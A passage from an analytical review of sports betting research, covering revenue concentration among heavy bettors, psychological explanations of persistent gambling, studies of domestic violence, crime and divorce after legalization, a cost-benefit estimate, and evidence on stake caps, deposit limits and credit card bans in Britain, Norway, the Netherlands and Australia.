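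The random assignment is only partly intact. The researchers asked for proof of opting out and dropped the 151 people who did not provide it, which left 96 in the opt-out group and 131 in the control group. People who complete such a task may differ from those who don't. The 96 staked about 113 Australian dollars each over the two weeks, compared with 186 in the control group. If opting out had no effect, the average for everyone assigned to opt out should also have been 186 dollars, so the people who were dropped would have had to stake:

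(247 × 186 − 96 × 113) ÷ 151 ≈ 232 dollars

That is about twice as much as the people who complied. Some difference is likely, because heavy bettors tend to have more accounts and so more opt-outs to prove. But the two groups in the analysis started with similar scores for gambling problems, which makes a twofold difference less likely. The messages probably increase betting, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

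The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and the gap in the number of bets narrowed over the two weeks. The bettors also knew which group they were in and may have treated the opt-out as a reason to take a break. Gambling Research Australia's *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm* (2024), the full report on the project, also analyzed 4,020 survey responses and found that people bet more and reported more harm with each extra message, though this is only a correlation.

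### Where the revenue comes from

Operators can treat customers differently, and they have a strong financial reason to. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, analyzed a year of records from about 139,000 accounts at seven companies that together had 85.5 percent of Britain's online betting market. In sports betting, the 1 percent of accounts with the highest stakes supplied 34.9 percent of the operators' revenue. The top 5 percent supplied 64.8 percent, and the top 20 percent 87.8 percent.

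Stakes may be even more concentrated in the United States. Auer and Griffiths, in *Differences in online gambling expenditure between players from Germany, Spain, Netherlands*, found that the top fifth of their American players staked 95 percent of the money in October 2025. Their data include casino games and come from a few gambling websites that were not a random sample.

The table shows what the British shares would mean for an invented sportsbook with 10,000 customers who lose $1 million a year in total.

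| Customers, ranked by stakes | Number | Share of revenue | Yearly loss per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 100 | 34.9% | $3,490 |
| Next 4% | 400 | 29.9% | $748 |
| Next 15% | 1,500 | 23.0% | $153 |
| Other 80% | 8,000 | 12.2% | $15 |

One customer in the top group is worth about as much as 230 in the bottom group. Suppose the company spends $500 a year on bonuses and staff time for each of its top 100 customers, or $50,000 in total. That spending pays for itself if it stops 15 of them from leaving. Spending $500 a year on a customer who loses $15 a year would never pay for itself.

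The concentration also affects which design a company chooses after an experiment. Suppose a new version of the app raises customers' losses by 10 percent in the top group and lowers them by 20 percent in the bottom group. The company takes in $34,900 more from the top group and $24,400 less from the bottom group. If it keeps whichever version earns more, it will keep this one, although 8,000 customers now spend less and only 100 spend more. This can happen even if nobody at the company intends to target heavy gamblers.

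Heavy spending and addiction overlap only partly. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, describes a Finnish survey in which 4.2 percent of gamblers accounted for half of all spending. Of these heavy spenders, 29 percent had a gambling problem, compared with 2.8 percent of all gamblers. *Half Of Sports Betting Revenue Comes From Problem Gamblers* reports a much more extreme estimate from Connecticut, where the roughly 2 percent of people with a severe gambling addiction supplied 51 percent of sports betting revenue.

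Estimates like these depend on surveys because account records don't show who has symptoms, but people remember their gambling badly. In one Australian comparison that Forrest and McHale cite, only 4 percent of customers reported their 30-day result to within 10 percent of the true figure. Wilbur, who worked on the card-record study with Taylor and McCarthy, told Clark of UC San Diego that much of the revenue comes from wealthier "whales", while the people with the most problems are probably lower-income "minnows".

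### Personal offers and limits on winners

Gambling companies use AI to choose which offers to send each customer, according to industry specialists interviewed in focus groups for *AI and player risk identification and response* (Ghaharian, Soligo and Bischoff, 2025). The same researchers reviewed 68 studies of how to detect risky gambling from account data. The number and size of a customer's deposits were among the best-supported warning signs. They also indicate how valuable a customer is to the company, so a system that sends the best offers to the people likely to spend the most will tend to target people at risk, unless the company excludes them.

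Some operators also run VIP schemes, in which a staff member looks after a big customer and can offer bonuses or gifts. The public evidence on these schemes is weak. In 2025 the bookmaker PointsBet accused its Australian rival Betr of getting over half its January net win from 20 VIPs, according to *Betr Sportsbook Used Just 20 VIP Gamblers For Over Half Of Revenue*. PointsBet was resisting a takeover by Betr at the time, and a few large bets can distort a single month. Even if the figure is right, the 20 customers may have become VIPs because they already bet so much.

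Operators limit how much consistent winners can bet. Only 4 percent of the more than 700,000 gamblers in Taylor and colleagues' card records came out ahead over five years, and *Most Gamblers Lose* reports the researchers' view that these limits help keep that share low.

In Forrest and McHale's figures, the top 1 percent of sports accounts placed 57 percent of the stakes but supplied only 35 percent of the revenue, so they lost about 40 percent as much per pound staked as everyone else. Some of them probably bet skillfully, and an operator would waste bonuses on them, so it has reason to tell winners from losers. Limits on winners do not make anyone bet more, but they leave the operator with heavy customers who mostly lose. These limits also show that operators can cap an individual account when they want to.

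### Why people keep betting

Psychologists often explain persistent gambling by variable rewards, which arrive after an unpredictable number of attempts. Animals that get food this way in experiments respond quickly and steadily, and they keep responding for a long time after the food stops. If a lever gives food on every fifth press, five presses in a row without food show that something has changed. If each press has a one in five chance of giving food, ten presses in a row will all fail about 11 percent of the time, so ten failures are only weak evidence of a change. A losing run similarly gives a bettor little reason to think that anything has changed.

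James, O'Malley and Tunney (2016), in *Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling*, argue that phones could speed up learning from variable rewards, because people already check them habitually in short bursts. This is a theory rather than an experimental result. Variable rewards can't be the whole explanation, since lotteries also have them but have a relatively weak link with addiction. The speed of betting probably matters as well.

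Not all bettors respond to losses by betting more. The University of Sydney's *Socioeconomic status and risk taking* (2026) analyzed the bets of 4,120 Australian customers. Those of low and middle socioeconomic status were more likely to keep betting after losses, but the low-status group also reduced its stakes.

A second theory separates wanting something from liking it. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found that rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical brain cells use to send signals, stopped seeking food. The rats still made the facial expressions that normally go with a pleasant taste when the researchers put sugar in their mouths. Berridge and Robinson proposed that repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system over-sensitive to reminders of the drug, while the pleasure stays the same or fades.

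On this theory, a notification could trigger a strong urge to bet in someone who no longer enjoys it much. The time and money people spend would then be a poor measure of their enjoyment. In *The association between gambling marketing and unplanned gambling spend*, Wardle, Critchlow and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of British sports bettors, and most people with gambling problems, said marketing had led them to spend money they hadn't planned to. But unplanned bets can still be enjoyable, so to test the theory, researchers would have to ask bettors about the urge and the enjoyment separately for each bet.

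### Separating design from access

The studies of legalization can't show how much harm these features add, because legal betting from home, heavy advertising and highly tuned apps reach a state's residents at about the same time, as they did in Ontario. If delinquency rose by 0.2 percentage points, a plain app without in-play bets or notifications might have caused all of that increase, or only half of it, and the credit reports would look the same. The same few companies also launched similar apps in state after state, so there is little variation in design to compare.

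Online betting has larger effects than retail betting, but the difference doesn't show the effect of design alone, because apps also save customers a trip and are open all night. Forrest and McHale describe one study that accounted for differences between online and in-person gamblers and found online gambling safer. One possible reason is that online customers can track their spending and set limits. But Lia Nower, whose team analyzes every sports bet in New Jersey, told Scientific American that only about 1 to 4 percent of customers under 25 use any of the safety features.

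To measure the effect of design directly, researchers would need to give similar customers different versions of the same app and track their spending, debts and symptoms. An operator that tests features on random groups of customers already has the spending data from such an experiment.

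## Weighing the harm against enjoyment and tax revenue

A fall in savings after legalization is harmful only if what bettors get is worth less to them than the money they give up, or if betting harms other people. People who take up skiing also save less, and few would call that harm. A bettor who understood the likely losses and thought the fun was worth them has paid for entertainment, but one who misjudged the losses, or staked more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance, has made a mistake. Betting can also harm people who never placed a bet, such as a woman whose partner attacks her after a bad result.

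### How far bettors misjudge their losses

In *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025) tried to measure how much betting comes from mistakes. They advertised on social media for Americans who bet at least weekly and had staked at least $100 in the past month. Participants linked their sportsbook accounts so the researchers could see their actual bets, and they answered three surveys between April and June 2024. Half of the final sample of 444 people staked more than $153 a week, and over a quarter staked more than $1,000.

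In each survey, participants predicted how much they would win or lose per $100 staked over the next 30 days. On average they expected to break even, but they lost $7.50. Paying a random group for accurate predictions made no difference to the answers, so the participants probably believed what they said.

Bad memory doesn't explain the error, because participants remembered their past results as slightly worse than they were and still expected to do better in future. When the researchers showed half of them their true past results, as some sportsbooks do to promote responsible gambling, their predictions did not fall on average. People who bet heavily on parlays made the largest errors, overestimating their returns by about 18 cents per dollar more than people who rarely bet on them. About 9 percent of participants were too pessimistic.

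### How much self-control matters

To measure self-control, the researchers offered a "Bet Less Bonus" that paid about 2 cents for each dollar by which participants cut their betting over the next month. They asked how much cash participants would accept instead. People content with their betting would value the bonus at the money they expected to earn from it, minus the fun they gave up. The researchers calculated this value as $15.72 on average. People who worried about betting too much would value the bonus more, because it would also help them cut down.

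The average participant valued the bonus at $17.58 and expected it to reduce their stakes by $274. The amount they would pay to stop themselves from staking one more dollar was therefore:

($17.58 − $15.72) ÷ $274 ≈ 0.7 cents

This is less than a tenth of the 7.5-cent error in their predictions, so misjudging the odds seems to matter much more than weak self-control. But the sample is a poor guide to people with serious gambling problems. It was 96 percent male, 82 percent had a bachelor's degree, and the average household income was $156,000. Participants scored 2.9 on a standard questionnaire about gambling problems, compared with 6.8 for weekly sports bettors in a national survey. People who hide their gambling are also unlikely to give researchers access to their accounts.

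Even so, a fifth of the participants said they bet too much. The researchers asked half the sample to choose weekly betting limits, and those limits would have reduced betting by only about 3 percent, although the self-control estimate implies that participants wanted a cut of nearly 8 percent. Many were unsure how much they would want to bet in later weeks, which may have made them reluctant to commit.

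### The tax that would correct the mistakes

If bettors underestimate the cost of a bet, a tax can bring the price they see closer to the real cost. Brown and colleagues estimate that the best single rate is 4.97 cents per dollar staked, compared with an average of 2.02 cents in 2023. Raising the tax to that rate would reduce betting by about 30 percent.

The rate is lower than the average mistake because heavy bettors in the sample misjudged their returns by less. Suppose one bettor stakes $1,000 a week and overestimates the return by 3 cents per dollar, while another stakes $100 and overestimates it by 14 cents. The simple average is 8.5 cents. But if a tax reduces both people's betting by the same percentage, most of the reduction comes from the first bettor, and the best rate is:

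(1,000 × 3 + 100 × 14) ÷ 1,100 = 4 cents

That is too high for the first bettor and much too low for the second, so a single rate would achieve only about half the benefit of a separate tax for each person, which no government could administer.

The estimate assumes that customers fully notice the tax, but people who overlook a 7.5-cent loss may also overlook slightly worse odds. The estimate also counts all betting not explained by the two measured mistakes as enjoyment, so any other mistake would make the best tax higher.

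The researchers also asked how much participants would need to be paid to stop betting for 30 days. The median answer was $100. Someone who stakes $153 a week would lose about $49 in that time that they did not expect to lose, so the month's betting still seems worth more to them than it costs. This was true of 93 percent of participants, which suggests that a ban would make them worse off. But answers to such questions vary greatly with the wording. If people can want something without liking it, as Berridge and Robinson proposed, those who crave betting might ask a high price to stop even if they hardly enjoy it.

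### Violence after unexpected losses

Brown and colleagues leave out harm to other people, and counting it would raise the best tax further. The best-designed study of such harm is *Sports Betting Legalization Amplifies Emotional Cues & Intimate Partner Violence* (Arnesen and Matsuzawa, 2025). It builds on research by the economists David Card and Gordon Dahl, who found that men attack their partners more often when the local football team loses a game it was expected to win. Betting odds already reflect what people know about the teams, so whether a favorite loses is close to random, which makes an upset loss a kind of natural experiment.

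Arnesen and Matsuzawa tested whether legal betting makes the reaction worse. They matched reports from 2,447 police agencies between 2011 and 2022 to the nearest NFL team's results. They counted assaults and intimidation by men against a wife or partner at home, from noon to midnight on Sundays during the season.

Legal betting added about 10 percentage points to the effect of an upset loss. The paper also gives figures of 6 to 7 points and of 8.5 to 9.6 percent, because it adds up the same estimates in different ways. In one version of the model, the parts are approximately:

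2.6 (upset loss, no legal betting) + 10.0 (extra effect where betting is legal) − 4.1 (legal betting by itself) = 8.5

Converted from logarithms, this is an 8.9 percent increase. Leaving out the 2.6 gives about 6 points. The negative term means that reported violence was lower under legal betting on Sundays when the local team didn't play. The researchers do not claim that betting caused this difference, but because of it, the study cannot show whether legalization raised domestic violence over a whole season.

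The evidence that betting worsens the reaction to an upset is stronger. Violence did not rise on the mornings before games. The extra violence after upsets came from states with mobile betting and was concentrated on Sundays just after payday, when people have more money to bet.

The number of extra reports is small. The average rate was 0.417 reports per 100,000 people each Sunday, so a 10 percent increase adds about 0.04. An NFL team has roughly one upset loss a season, so among 200 million people that would be about 80 extra reports a year. The true number of attacks is higher, because many victims never call the police and the estimate covers only one kind of loss in one sport.

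### Crime around games

Wang and Gong (2026), in *The Impact of Legalized Sports Betting on Aggression*, report much larger effects. They counted assaults, thefts and property damage from the start of a game until four hours after it ended, and used the difference from the same hours the day before as the outcome in a difference-in-differences design. Dolan (2026), in *Legalized sports betting linked to a rise in violent crimes and property theft*, reports that the data cover 1,641 games in the four major leagues before the pandemic and 772 after play resumed.

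Crime around games rose by 30 to 70 percent after legalization, and assaults rose by up to 93 percent around home games with unexpected results (Rice University's *Legal sports betting linked to sharp increases in violent crime, study finds*). Before the pandemic, the increase followed surprising results in games that had seemed predictable, which suggests that betting losses were the cause. Afterwards, close games and overtime also predicted crime. But the two periods include different states, so the difference may not reflect a change in bettors' behavior.

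The 93 percent figure is too large to attribute to betting alone. If new bettors are 3.1 percent of the population, they would have to commit almost as many extra assaults as the whole population committed before. Wang also told Dolan that nearby areas in states without legal betting saw similar increases. In Goss and Mangrum's data, only about a seventh as many people took up betting in those areas, so a similar rise in crime suggests another cause. One possible cause is a change in which police agencies supplied data, since Arnesen and Matsuzawa warn that agencies join the national crime database at different times.

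### Divorce

*The Impact of Legalized Sports Betting on Divorce* (Muniz-Fernandez, Humphreys and Ruseski, 2026) used yearly state data from 2012 to 2023 and a difference-in-differences design to estimate that legalization raised the annual divorce rate by 0.107 percentage points and the share of men who are divorced by 0.276 points. Both effects grew gradually, which is consistent with betting slowly damaging couples' finances.

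The divorce rate rose by about one divorce a year per 1,000 people. States usually record two or three per 1,000 residents, so if the study's rate covers all residents, divorce would have risen by a third or more. If it covers only married people, the proportional rise would be much smaller. The increase in divorced men implies about six more divorced men for every 100 men who took up betting, assuming that 3.1 percent of adults did so and that three-quarters of them were men.

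Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, objects that divorce fell in the states that legalized betting, though that alone does not undermine a comparison between states. His more serious objection is that the comparison states include Utah, Texas and Alabama, where marriage may have been changing differently for religious and economic reasons.

*The Impact of Sports Betting Legalization on Marital Status* (Njogu 2026), a master's thesis, also finds more divorce after legalization, but retail betting accounts for the effect. The estimates for online betting are smaller and statistically insignificant. This casts more doubt on the financial explanation, because if debt from betting apps were breaking up marriages, online betting should have had the larger effect.

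### The case for legalization

Most people who bet do not come to serious harm. In Brown and colleagues' sample, 81 percent said that betting made sport more fun to watch, and only 2 percent said they bet because they couldn't stop. They quote David Forman of the American Gaming Association, who calls betting "an entertainment option". In *The Effects of Sports Betting Legalization on Irresponsible Gambling*, the share of people spending over 1 percent of their income on gambling rose by 0.8 percentage points to just 1.0 percent, but most of the other 99 percent do not bet at all. If take-up is 3.1 percent, that rise equals about a quarter of new bettors, although 1 percent of income is a low threshold for harm.

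Kurt Rotthoff, an economist at Seton Hall University, argues that researchers have counted the costs of legal betting and mostly ignored the benefits. Edelstein (2025) summarizes his paper in *Seton Hall Prof Fires Back At Academia Slamming Legalized Sports Betting*. Rotthoff cites an estimate that 28 percent of American adults bet through illegal sportsbooks in 2017. Customers cannot sue an illegal bookmaker who refuses to pay, and the bookmaker may use threats to collect debts, whereas courts can enforce legal bets as contracts. Legal sportsbooks also lose money when players fix games, so they have a reason to look for suspicious bets. States had collected almost $9 billion in tax by the time Rotthoff finished the paper. He concludes that legal betting is a net benefit if states regulate it properly.

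Rotthoff also points out that bettors in Baker and colleagues' data deposited an average of $102 per quarter, or 0.66 percent of their income. The top third deposited $299, which is less than 2 percent if their incomes were similar. If they got back about three-quarters of that, they lost roughly half a percent of their income, an ordinary amount to spend on a hobby.

His objection that Baker and colleagues cannot link betting to lower investment within the same household is less convincing, because in the published version of their study the heaviest bettors cut their own investment deposits by more than half. The 28 percent figure for illegal betting also looks high, since only 13.9 percent of households in Baker and colleagues' sample bet online in states where it was legal.

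Restrictions could also send customers back to illegal sites. McCarthy told Sports Law Expert that many high-volume bettors would move to offshore or illegal markets if Congress made their losses less tax-deductible. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, illegal betting replaced only about 4 percent of the legal betting that the bonus removed. But the bonus lasted one month and participants may not have reported all their illegal bets, so a permanent tax could push more people to illegal sites.

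### What the tax revenue is worth

States collected about $3.3 billion from sports betting in 2025, or 0.2 percent of their $1.5 trillion in tax revenue, according to *A Bad Bet* by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. Tobacco brought in $14.8 billion. Coombs and colleagues estimate that legalization cost states more in lottery revenue than it raised from sports betting, although the estimate is imprecise.

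The Manhattan Institute also estimates what legal betting costs Ohio, which collected $209 million from it in a year. It assumes that legalization gave 46,523 more people a gambling problem, a rise of half a percentage point. About 9,770 of them would be on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Treating their gambling and related illnesses would cost $93 million to $120 million. Another $45 million to $62 million would go to child maltreatment cases, based on a study by Wilken that found legalization raised investigations by 5 to 7 percent.

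These parts add up to between $138 million and $182 million, although the report gives the lower figure as $134 million. Even the higher total is less than the $209 million in revenue. Adding a possible lottery loss of up to $39 million raises costs above revenue only near the top of the range. The report's own example does not support its summary's claim that costs "well exceed revenue" under reasonable assumptions.

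Some of the assumptions also make the costs too high. The calculation attributes the whole difference in medical costs between problem gamblers and other people to gambling, but many problem gamblers had depression or another addiction first. The federal government also pays more than half of Ohio's Medicaid costs. But the calculation leaves out some costs. Guo and colleagues estimate that food shortages caused by legalization in nine states added $130.2 million a year to healthcare spending.

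### Where the balance tips

The amounts in state budgets are small compared with the money that bettors lose. Sportsbooks kept about $16.9 billion in 2025, five times what the states collected in tax. Whether legalization does more good than harm therefore depends mainly on what customers got for that money:

net benefit = value of enjoyment − customers' losses + tax revenue

The tax is added back because it is the part of customers' losses that goes to the public.

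Brown and colleagues' results give a rough value for enjoyment. Participants said they would bet about 11 percent less for each extra cent that a dollar staked cost them. If that held at every price, the typical participant, who stakes about $656 in 30 days, would get enjoyment worth:

656 × $0.01 ÷ 0.11 ≈ $60

This is about $1.20 for each dollar of the $49 lost. Using the $100 that participants asked for to stop betting would give about $2 per dollar lost, so the lower figure is more cautious.

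Suppose most bettors get $1.20 of enjoyment for each dollar they lose, but people with a gambling problem get none. The table shows the result in billions of dollars for 2025, depending on the share of losses that comes from people with a problem.

| Share of losses from people with a problem | Net gain to bettors | Tax revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.4 | +3.3 | +6.7 |
| 15 percent | +0.3 | +3.3 | +3.6 |
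| 33 percent | −3.3 | +3.3 | 0 |
| 51 percent | −7.0 | +3.3 | −3.7 |

The 15 percent figure is a minimum from the Finnish survey of heavy spenders (29 percent of half of all spending). The 51 percent figure is the Connecticut estimate. The two surveys therefore lead to opposite conclusions about legalization, even if ordinary bettors' enjoyment has the same value in both calculations.

A value of zero is too low for problem gamblers who still enjoy some of their bets. But the money they lose can understate the harm, since someone who loses $5,000 and then goes bankrupt is worse off by more than $5,000. The table also leaves out sportsbooks' profits, which would raise every total, and harm to other people, which would lower them. It counts a dollar lost by a poor household the same as a dollar lost by a rich one.

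Rotthoff's point about illegal bookmakers could also change the result. If some customers would have lost the same money illegally, legalization did not cause those losses, but the state still gains the tax. The total in the bottom row would become positive if more than about half of the losses had moved from illegal bookmakers. Baker and colleagues' published estimate suggests that much less did. Investment fell by about four-fifths as much as customers lost, so most of that money would otherwise have been invested. If the other fifth had all come from illegal betting, the bottom row would improve only from −3.7 to −2.3.

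## Limits on stakes, deposits and losses

Whether legal betting does more good than harm depends heavily on how much of the money comes from people with a gambling problem. Governments can try to reduce that share by capping what anyone can spend. A cap of $1,000 a month doesn't affect someone who bets $10 each Sunday, but someone with a gambling problem may reach it in an evening. A stake limit caps a single bet, a deposit limit caps how much a customer pays into an account over a period, and a loss limit caps stakes minus winnings.

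Most of the evidence comes from Europe and Australia and concerns slot machines and online casinos, where people can bet every few seconds. The results may not carry over to sportsbooks. Countries also tend to introduce a limit nationwide on a single day, so researchers usually have to compare a country with its own past.

### Lower maximum stakes in Britain

Fixed odds betting terminals are touchscreen machines in British betting shops, best known for roulette. In April 2019 the government cut the maximum stake on them from £100 to £2. The cap limits how fast a customer can lose:

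expected loss per hour = stake × bets per hour × house margin

Roulette has a margin of 2.7 percent, and the terminals allowed one spin every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour. A customer staking the maximum on every spin therefore lost an average of £486 an hour before the cut and £9.72 after it.

It is much harder to say how far people's actual losses fell. Most customers had staked far less than £100, and they could switch to the slot games on the same machines, which already had a £2 limit, or gamble online. *Changes in land-based gambling premises in London, Great Britain, 2020–2025* recounts that the cut prompted predictions of widespread shop closures. Less than a year after the cut, the pandemic shut every shop, which makes the cut's longer-run effect hard to isolate.

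In 2025 Britain also capped stakes on online slots, at £5 a spin for all adults from April and £2 for those aged 18 to 24 from May. Each spin must last at least 2.5 seconds. If a slot keeps 4 percent of stakes, a player who bets the maximum without a break loses £288 an hour on average, about 30 times as much as at the terminals. A player under 25 loses £115. Researchers may eventually be able to estimate the effect of the lower cap better by comparing players just before and just after their 25th birthday than by comparing national figures before and after the rule.

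A cap on each bet would do less to slow ordinary sports betting, because a customer with $100 to stake on a game could place twenty $5 bets on the same team unless the cap applied to the whole event. The cap would matter more for rapid in-play bets. At $5 a bet and a 10 percent margin, someone who placed 60 bets during a game would lose $30 on average.

### Norway's slot machines

Norway banned slot machines from accepting banknotes in 2006 and removed the machines in July 2007. Norsk Tipping, the state-owned gambling company, later installed replacements that require a personal card and enforce loss limits.

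Some of the best evidence of an effect on harm comes from the banknote ban. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, a review, describes two analyses by Hansen and Rossow, who found that Norwegian adolescents gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems after the ban. The fall in the share who gambled at least 80 times a year was about three times larger than the fall in the share who gambled at least 20 times, so the ban may have affected frequent gamblers most.

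Australia's Northern Territory later made the opposite change, allowing machines in pubs and clubs to take notes, with up to A$1,000 loaded at a time. Losses rose significantly, and *Evaluating changes in electronic gambling machine policy on user losses* concludes that the note acceptors were very likely the reason. The territory also raised the permitted number of machines, but this is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the effect was strongest in venues that already had the maximum number.

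Reducing the number of gambling machines without changing how they work may achieve little. According to the review, gambling revenue increased when South Australia cut the number allowed in each venue. If machines often stand idle, players can still find a free one after a cut.

The evidence on removing the machines altogether is less precise. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* finds that the share of Norwegians who gambled fell most steeply between 2005 and 2007, when the slot machine rules changed. Participation also fell in Denmark and, more gradually, in Sweden, but rose in Finland. Norway might therefore have seen some decline without the new rules, though the timing of the steepest fall suggests that they contributed. Slot play later increased again. Participation is also a poor measure of spending or harm, because it counts someone who buys one lottery ticket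 the same as someone who gambles every day.

In a betting app, the closest equivalent of a slot machine's note acceptor is a stored bank card that allows one-click deposits. A rule that slowed those deposits might reduce heavy betting, but evidence from adolescents using slot machines is not a good basis for estimating by how much.

### Limits that cover more than one site

In 2016, Norsk Tipping capped a customer's total monthly losses across all its games, including sports betting, at 20,000 kroner, then over $2,000. Auer, Reiestad and Griffiths surveyed 2,352 of its online customers about the limit in *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*. Four-fifths approved of it, and very few played with other operators after reaching their limits. But the survey would have missed people who had already left for foreign sites.

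Since 2021, Germany has limited deposits to €1,000 a month across all licensed gambling sites, including sportsbooks. A central database tracks each customer's total, so opening another licensed account does not raise the limit. Operators can allow more if a customer passes a financial check. Sasaki, Cohen and Rose-Berman (2026), in *Sensible sports betting*, report that mandatory deposit limits in Germany reduced problem gambling and average losses in other forms of online gambling, but they do not give the size of either effect. Losses on licensed sites could also fall because people moved to unlicensed ones, so the claim is weak evidence for the policy.

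Sweden capped online casino deposits at 5,000 kronor a week from July 2020 to November 2021. The cap did not cover sports betting, and it applied to each operator separately, so a customer with accounts at three operators could deposit 15,000 kronor a week. The government introduced it as an emergency measure during the pandemic, when people were spending more time at home and sports schedules were disrupted. Because of these changes, comparing Swedish gambling before and after the cap gives little evidence of its effect.

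### The Dutch deposit thresholds

The Netherlands has much better data. In October 2024 it introduced two rules for licensed gambling sites:

- Customers who want a deposit limit above €350 a month, or €150 if they are under 24, must contact the operator to ask for it.
- Operators should block further deposits once a customer's deposits minus withdrawals exceed €700 in a month, or €300 for young adults, unless they can establish that the customer can afford to lose more.

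The second rule is an affordability check: customers who want to keep spending must be able to afford it. *Measurement of effects on online gambling* (2026), by the Dutch gambling regulator Kansspelautoriteit, tracks accounts at 29 operators from July 2024 to May 2025. The share of accounts above the net deposit thresholds fell from 9.7 percent to 3.8 percent in the first month. It reached 2.2 percent in March 2025, after the regulator told operators to improve their checks.

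Average losses per account fell from €116 a month in the eight months before the rules to €81 in the eight months after. The share of accounts losing over €1,000 a month dropped from 3.9 to 0.9 percent, and the share of operators' revenue from such accounts fell from 74 to 21 percent. Losses per account also fell clearly in sports betting, although the operators' data cover far more spending on casino games than on sports.

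The rise in the gambling tax from 30.5 to 34.2 percent in January 2025 does not explain the fall in losses. Losses fell immediately in October 2024 and then stayed fairly stable. There was no comparison country, but developments elsewhere in Europe do not explain the fall either. Kansspelautoriteit's *Factsheet jaarverslag 2025* (2026) puts the decline in Dutch online gambling revenue at 18.5 percent in 2025, while licensed online gambling in the EU grew by 11 percent that year, according to industry data in its *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* (2026).

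The fall per account overstates the fall per person, because the thresholds apply separately at each operator and some customers opened more accounts. By the second half of 2025, players visited an average of 3.2 licensed operators, up from 2.8 a year earlier. Someone with three accounts can deposit €2,100 a month before all three operators have to act.

| Average monthly loss | Before the rules | Second half of 2025 | Change |
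|---|---|---|---|
| Per account | €116 | €73 | −37% |
| Per player | €160 | €124 | −23% |

The "before" figures cover slightly different months of 2024, and the figures per player come from a panel of only about 300 online gamblers, whose devices record the sites they visit. Still, the comparison suggests that over a third of the apparent reduction came from people spreading their losses over more accounts. But 60 percent of players used only one operator, so not everyone can or wants to do this. A limit shared across licensed operators, like Germany's, would prevent people from getting around it by opening more accounts, but they could still use illegal sites.

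### How many Dutch players moved to illegal sites

The regulator first found a 23 percent rise in Google searches for illegal gambling sites after October 2024 and took this as a sign that the illegal market had grown. It later traced the extreme swings in its search data to three sites and suspected that someone had manipulated the figures. After it removed those sites from the data, it estimated that licensed operators took 56 percent of online gambling revenue in the first half of 2025 and 53 percent in the second.

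By October 2026, the regulator estimated that legal gambling had captured 59 percent of Dutch market revenue in 2025, up from 54 percent in 2024 (Evans, 2026, *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue*). The newer and earlier estimates conflict on whether gambling moved to illegal operators. Combined with the revenue figures, the newer shares imply that illegal revenue fell from about €1.26 billion in 2024 to €0.84 billion in 2025. Under the earlier estimates, it rose from about €470 million in the first half of 2025 to €530 million in the second.

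Neither estimate fits easily with the number of players. In the second half of 2025, about 50,000 people a month used illegal sites, compared with 500,000 who used licensed ones. If illegal sites won €530 million in those six months, their customers lost an average of almost €1,800 a month each, nine times as much as licensed customers. Some very heavy gamblers may have moved to illegal sites, but the number of illegal players could also easily be wrong, because a tenth of a 300-person panel is only 30 people. The limits clearly reduced spending on licensed sites, but their effect on total gambling remains uncertain.

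There is even less evidence of an effect on harm. In a survey of 7,608 Dutch people in spring 2025, 9 percent of online gamblers had a high risk of gambling problems, the same as a year earlier. The share at moderate risk rose from 9 to 11 percent. If about 5.5 percent of respondents gambled online, as in the general population, the high-risk estimate is based on roughly 400 people and has a margin of error of almost 3 points, too large to detect a fall from 9 to 7 percent. Some people may also have reported problems that began before the rules took effect.

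### Affordability checks for sports bettors

Few of the American bettors in the earlier bank data would reach the Dutch thresholds. The top third of bettors in Baker and colleagues' records deposited an average of about $100 a month, and the active bettors whom Goss and Mangrum tracked deposited over $300, both well below the €700 threshold (roughly $780). That threshold could affect much of the industry's revenue, because a small number of customers stake most of the money. But many people who fall behind on their debts after betting may never reach it.

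The SAFE Bet Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require an affordability check before a customer could bet more than $1,000 in a day or $10,000 in a month. These thresholds count stakes, not deposits. If a sportsbook keeps 10 percent of stakes, betting $10,000 costs a customer about $1,000, or 11 percent of the median monthly income in Taylor and colleagues' 2024 sample. The monthly check would therefore come only after spending far above that study's lowest threshold, 1 percent of income. The bill would also limit customers to five deposits in 24 hours, which could slow someone chasing losses even if they bet too little to trigger a check.

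Sasaki and colleagues write that VIP scheme membership fell sharply as Britain moved towards affordability checks. But Britain also restricted VIP schemes directly in 2020, so the fall is not good evidence of the checks' effect. Operators can also set limits voluntarily. Sasaki and colleagues report that Flutter, which owns the American sportsbook FanDuel, caps deposits at £500 a month for customers under 25 in Britain and Ireland.

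### Bans on credit cards

Britain banned gambling with credit cards in April 2020 to stop people from gambling with borrowed money. The ban could affect only a small part of the market, because credit cards made up 5.7 percent of deposits in a sample of online accounts from 2018 and 2019, according to SBC News' *NatCen* (2024).

The ban stopped most payments by credit card. A large bank told the regulator that these transactions fell to a very low level, and that most of the rest went to lotteries and competitions the ban didn't cover (Gambling Commission's *Prohibition of gambling on credit cards*). But customers could still borrow in other ways. NatCen's *Evaluation of the Credit Card Ban* drew on surveys from before and after the ban and interviews with people who had used credit cards to gamble. Most gamblers said their borrowing had not changed. People with few or no gambling problems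 were more likely to report a reduction than those with moderate or severe problems. The pandemic began at the same time, so the evaluation could not fully separate the ban's effects from the pandemic's.

Australia banned credit cards for online gambling in June 2024. The ban provides better evidence on sports betting because researchers could observe what people spent. *Gambling with money you don't have*, a research note from the e61 Institute, uses bank transaction data. People who had used credit cards cut their gambling spending by about A$50 a fortnight, and a third stopped altogether in the six weeks after the ban, according to The Straight's *Credit card ban makes small dent in online gambling spend*.

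These people were in a stronger financial position than other gamblers, and the largest reductions came from casual gamblers who made small bets. They seem to have stopped because switching payment methods was inconvenient, not because they had no other money. The ban did not significantly increase their savings or reduce their debts in the short term. The ban therefore reduced sports betting mainly among people least likely to be in trouble.

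Credit card bans may still prevent some expensive borrowing. Sasaki and colleagues cite US government research that found the share of card accounts paying cash-advance fees rose sharply when Kansas and Ohio legalized sports betting. A customer who pays by debit card avoids those fees but can still lose money needed for rent.

### Voluntary limits, prompts and messages

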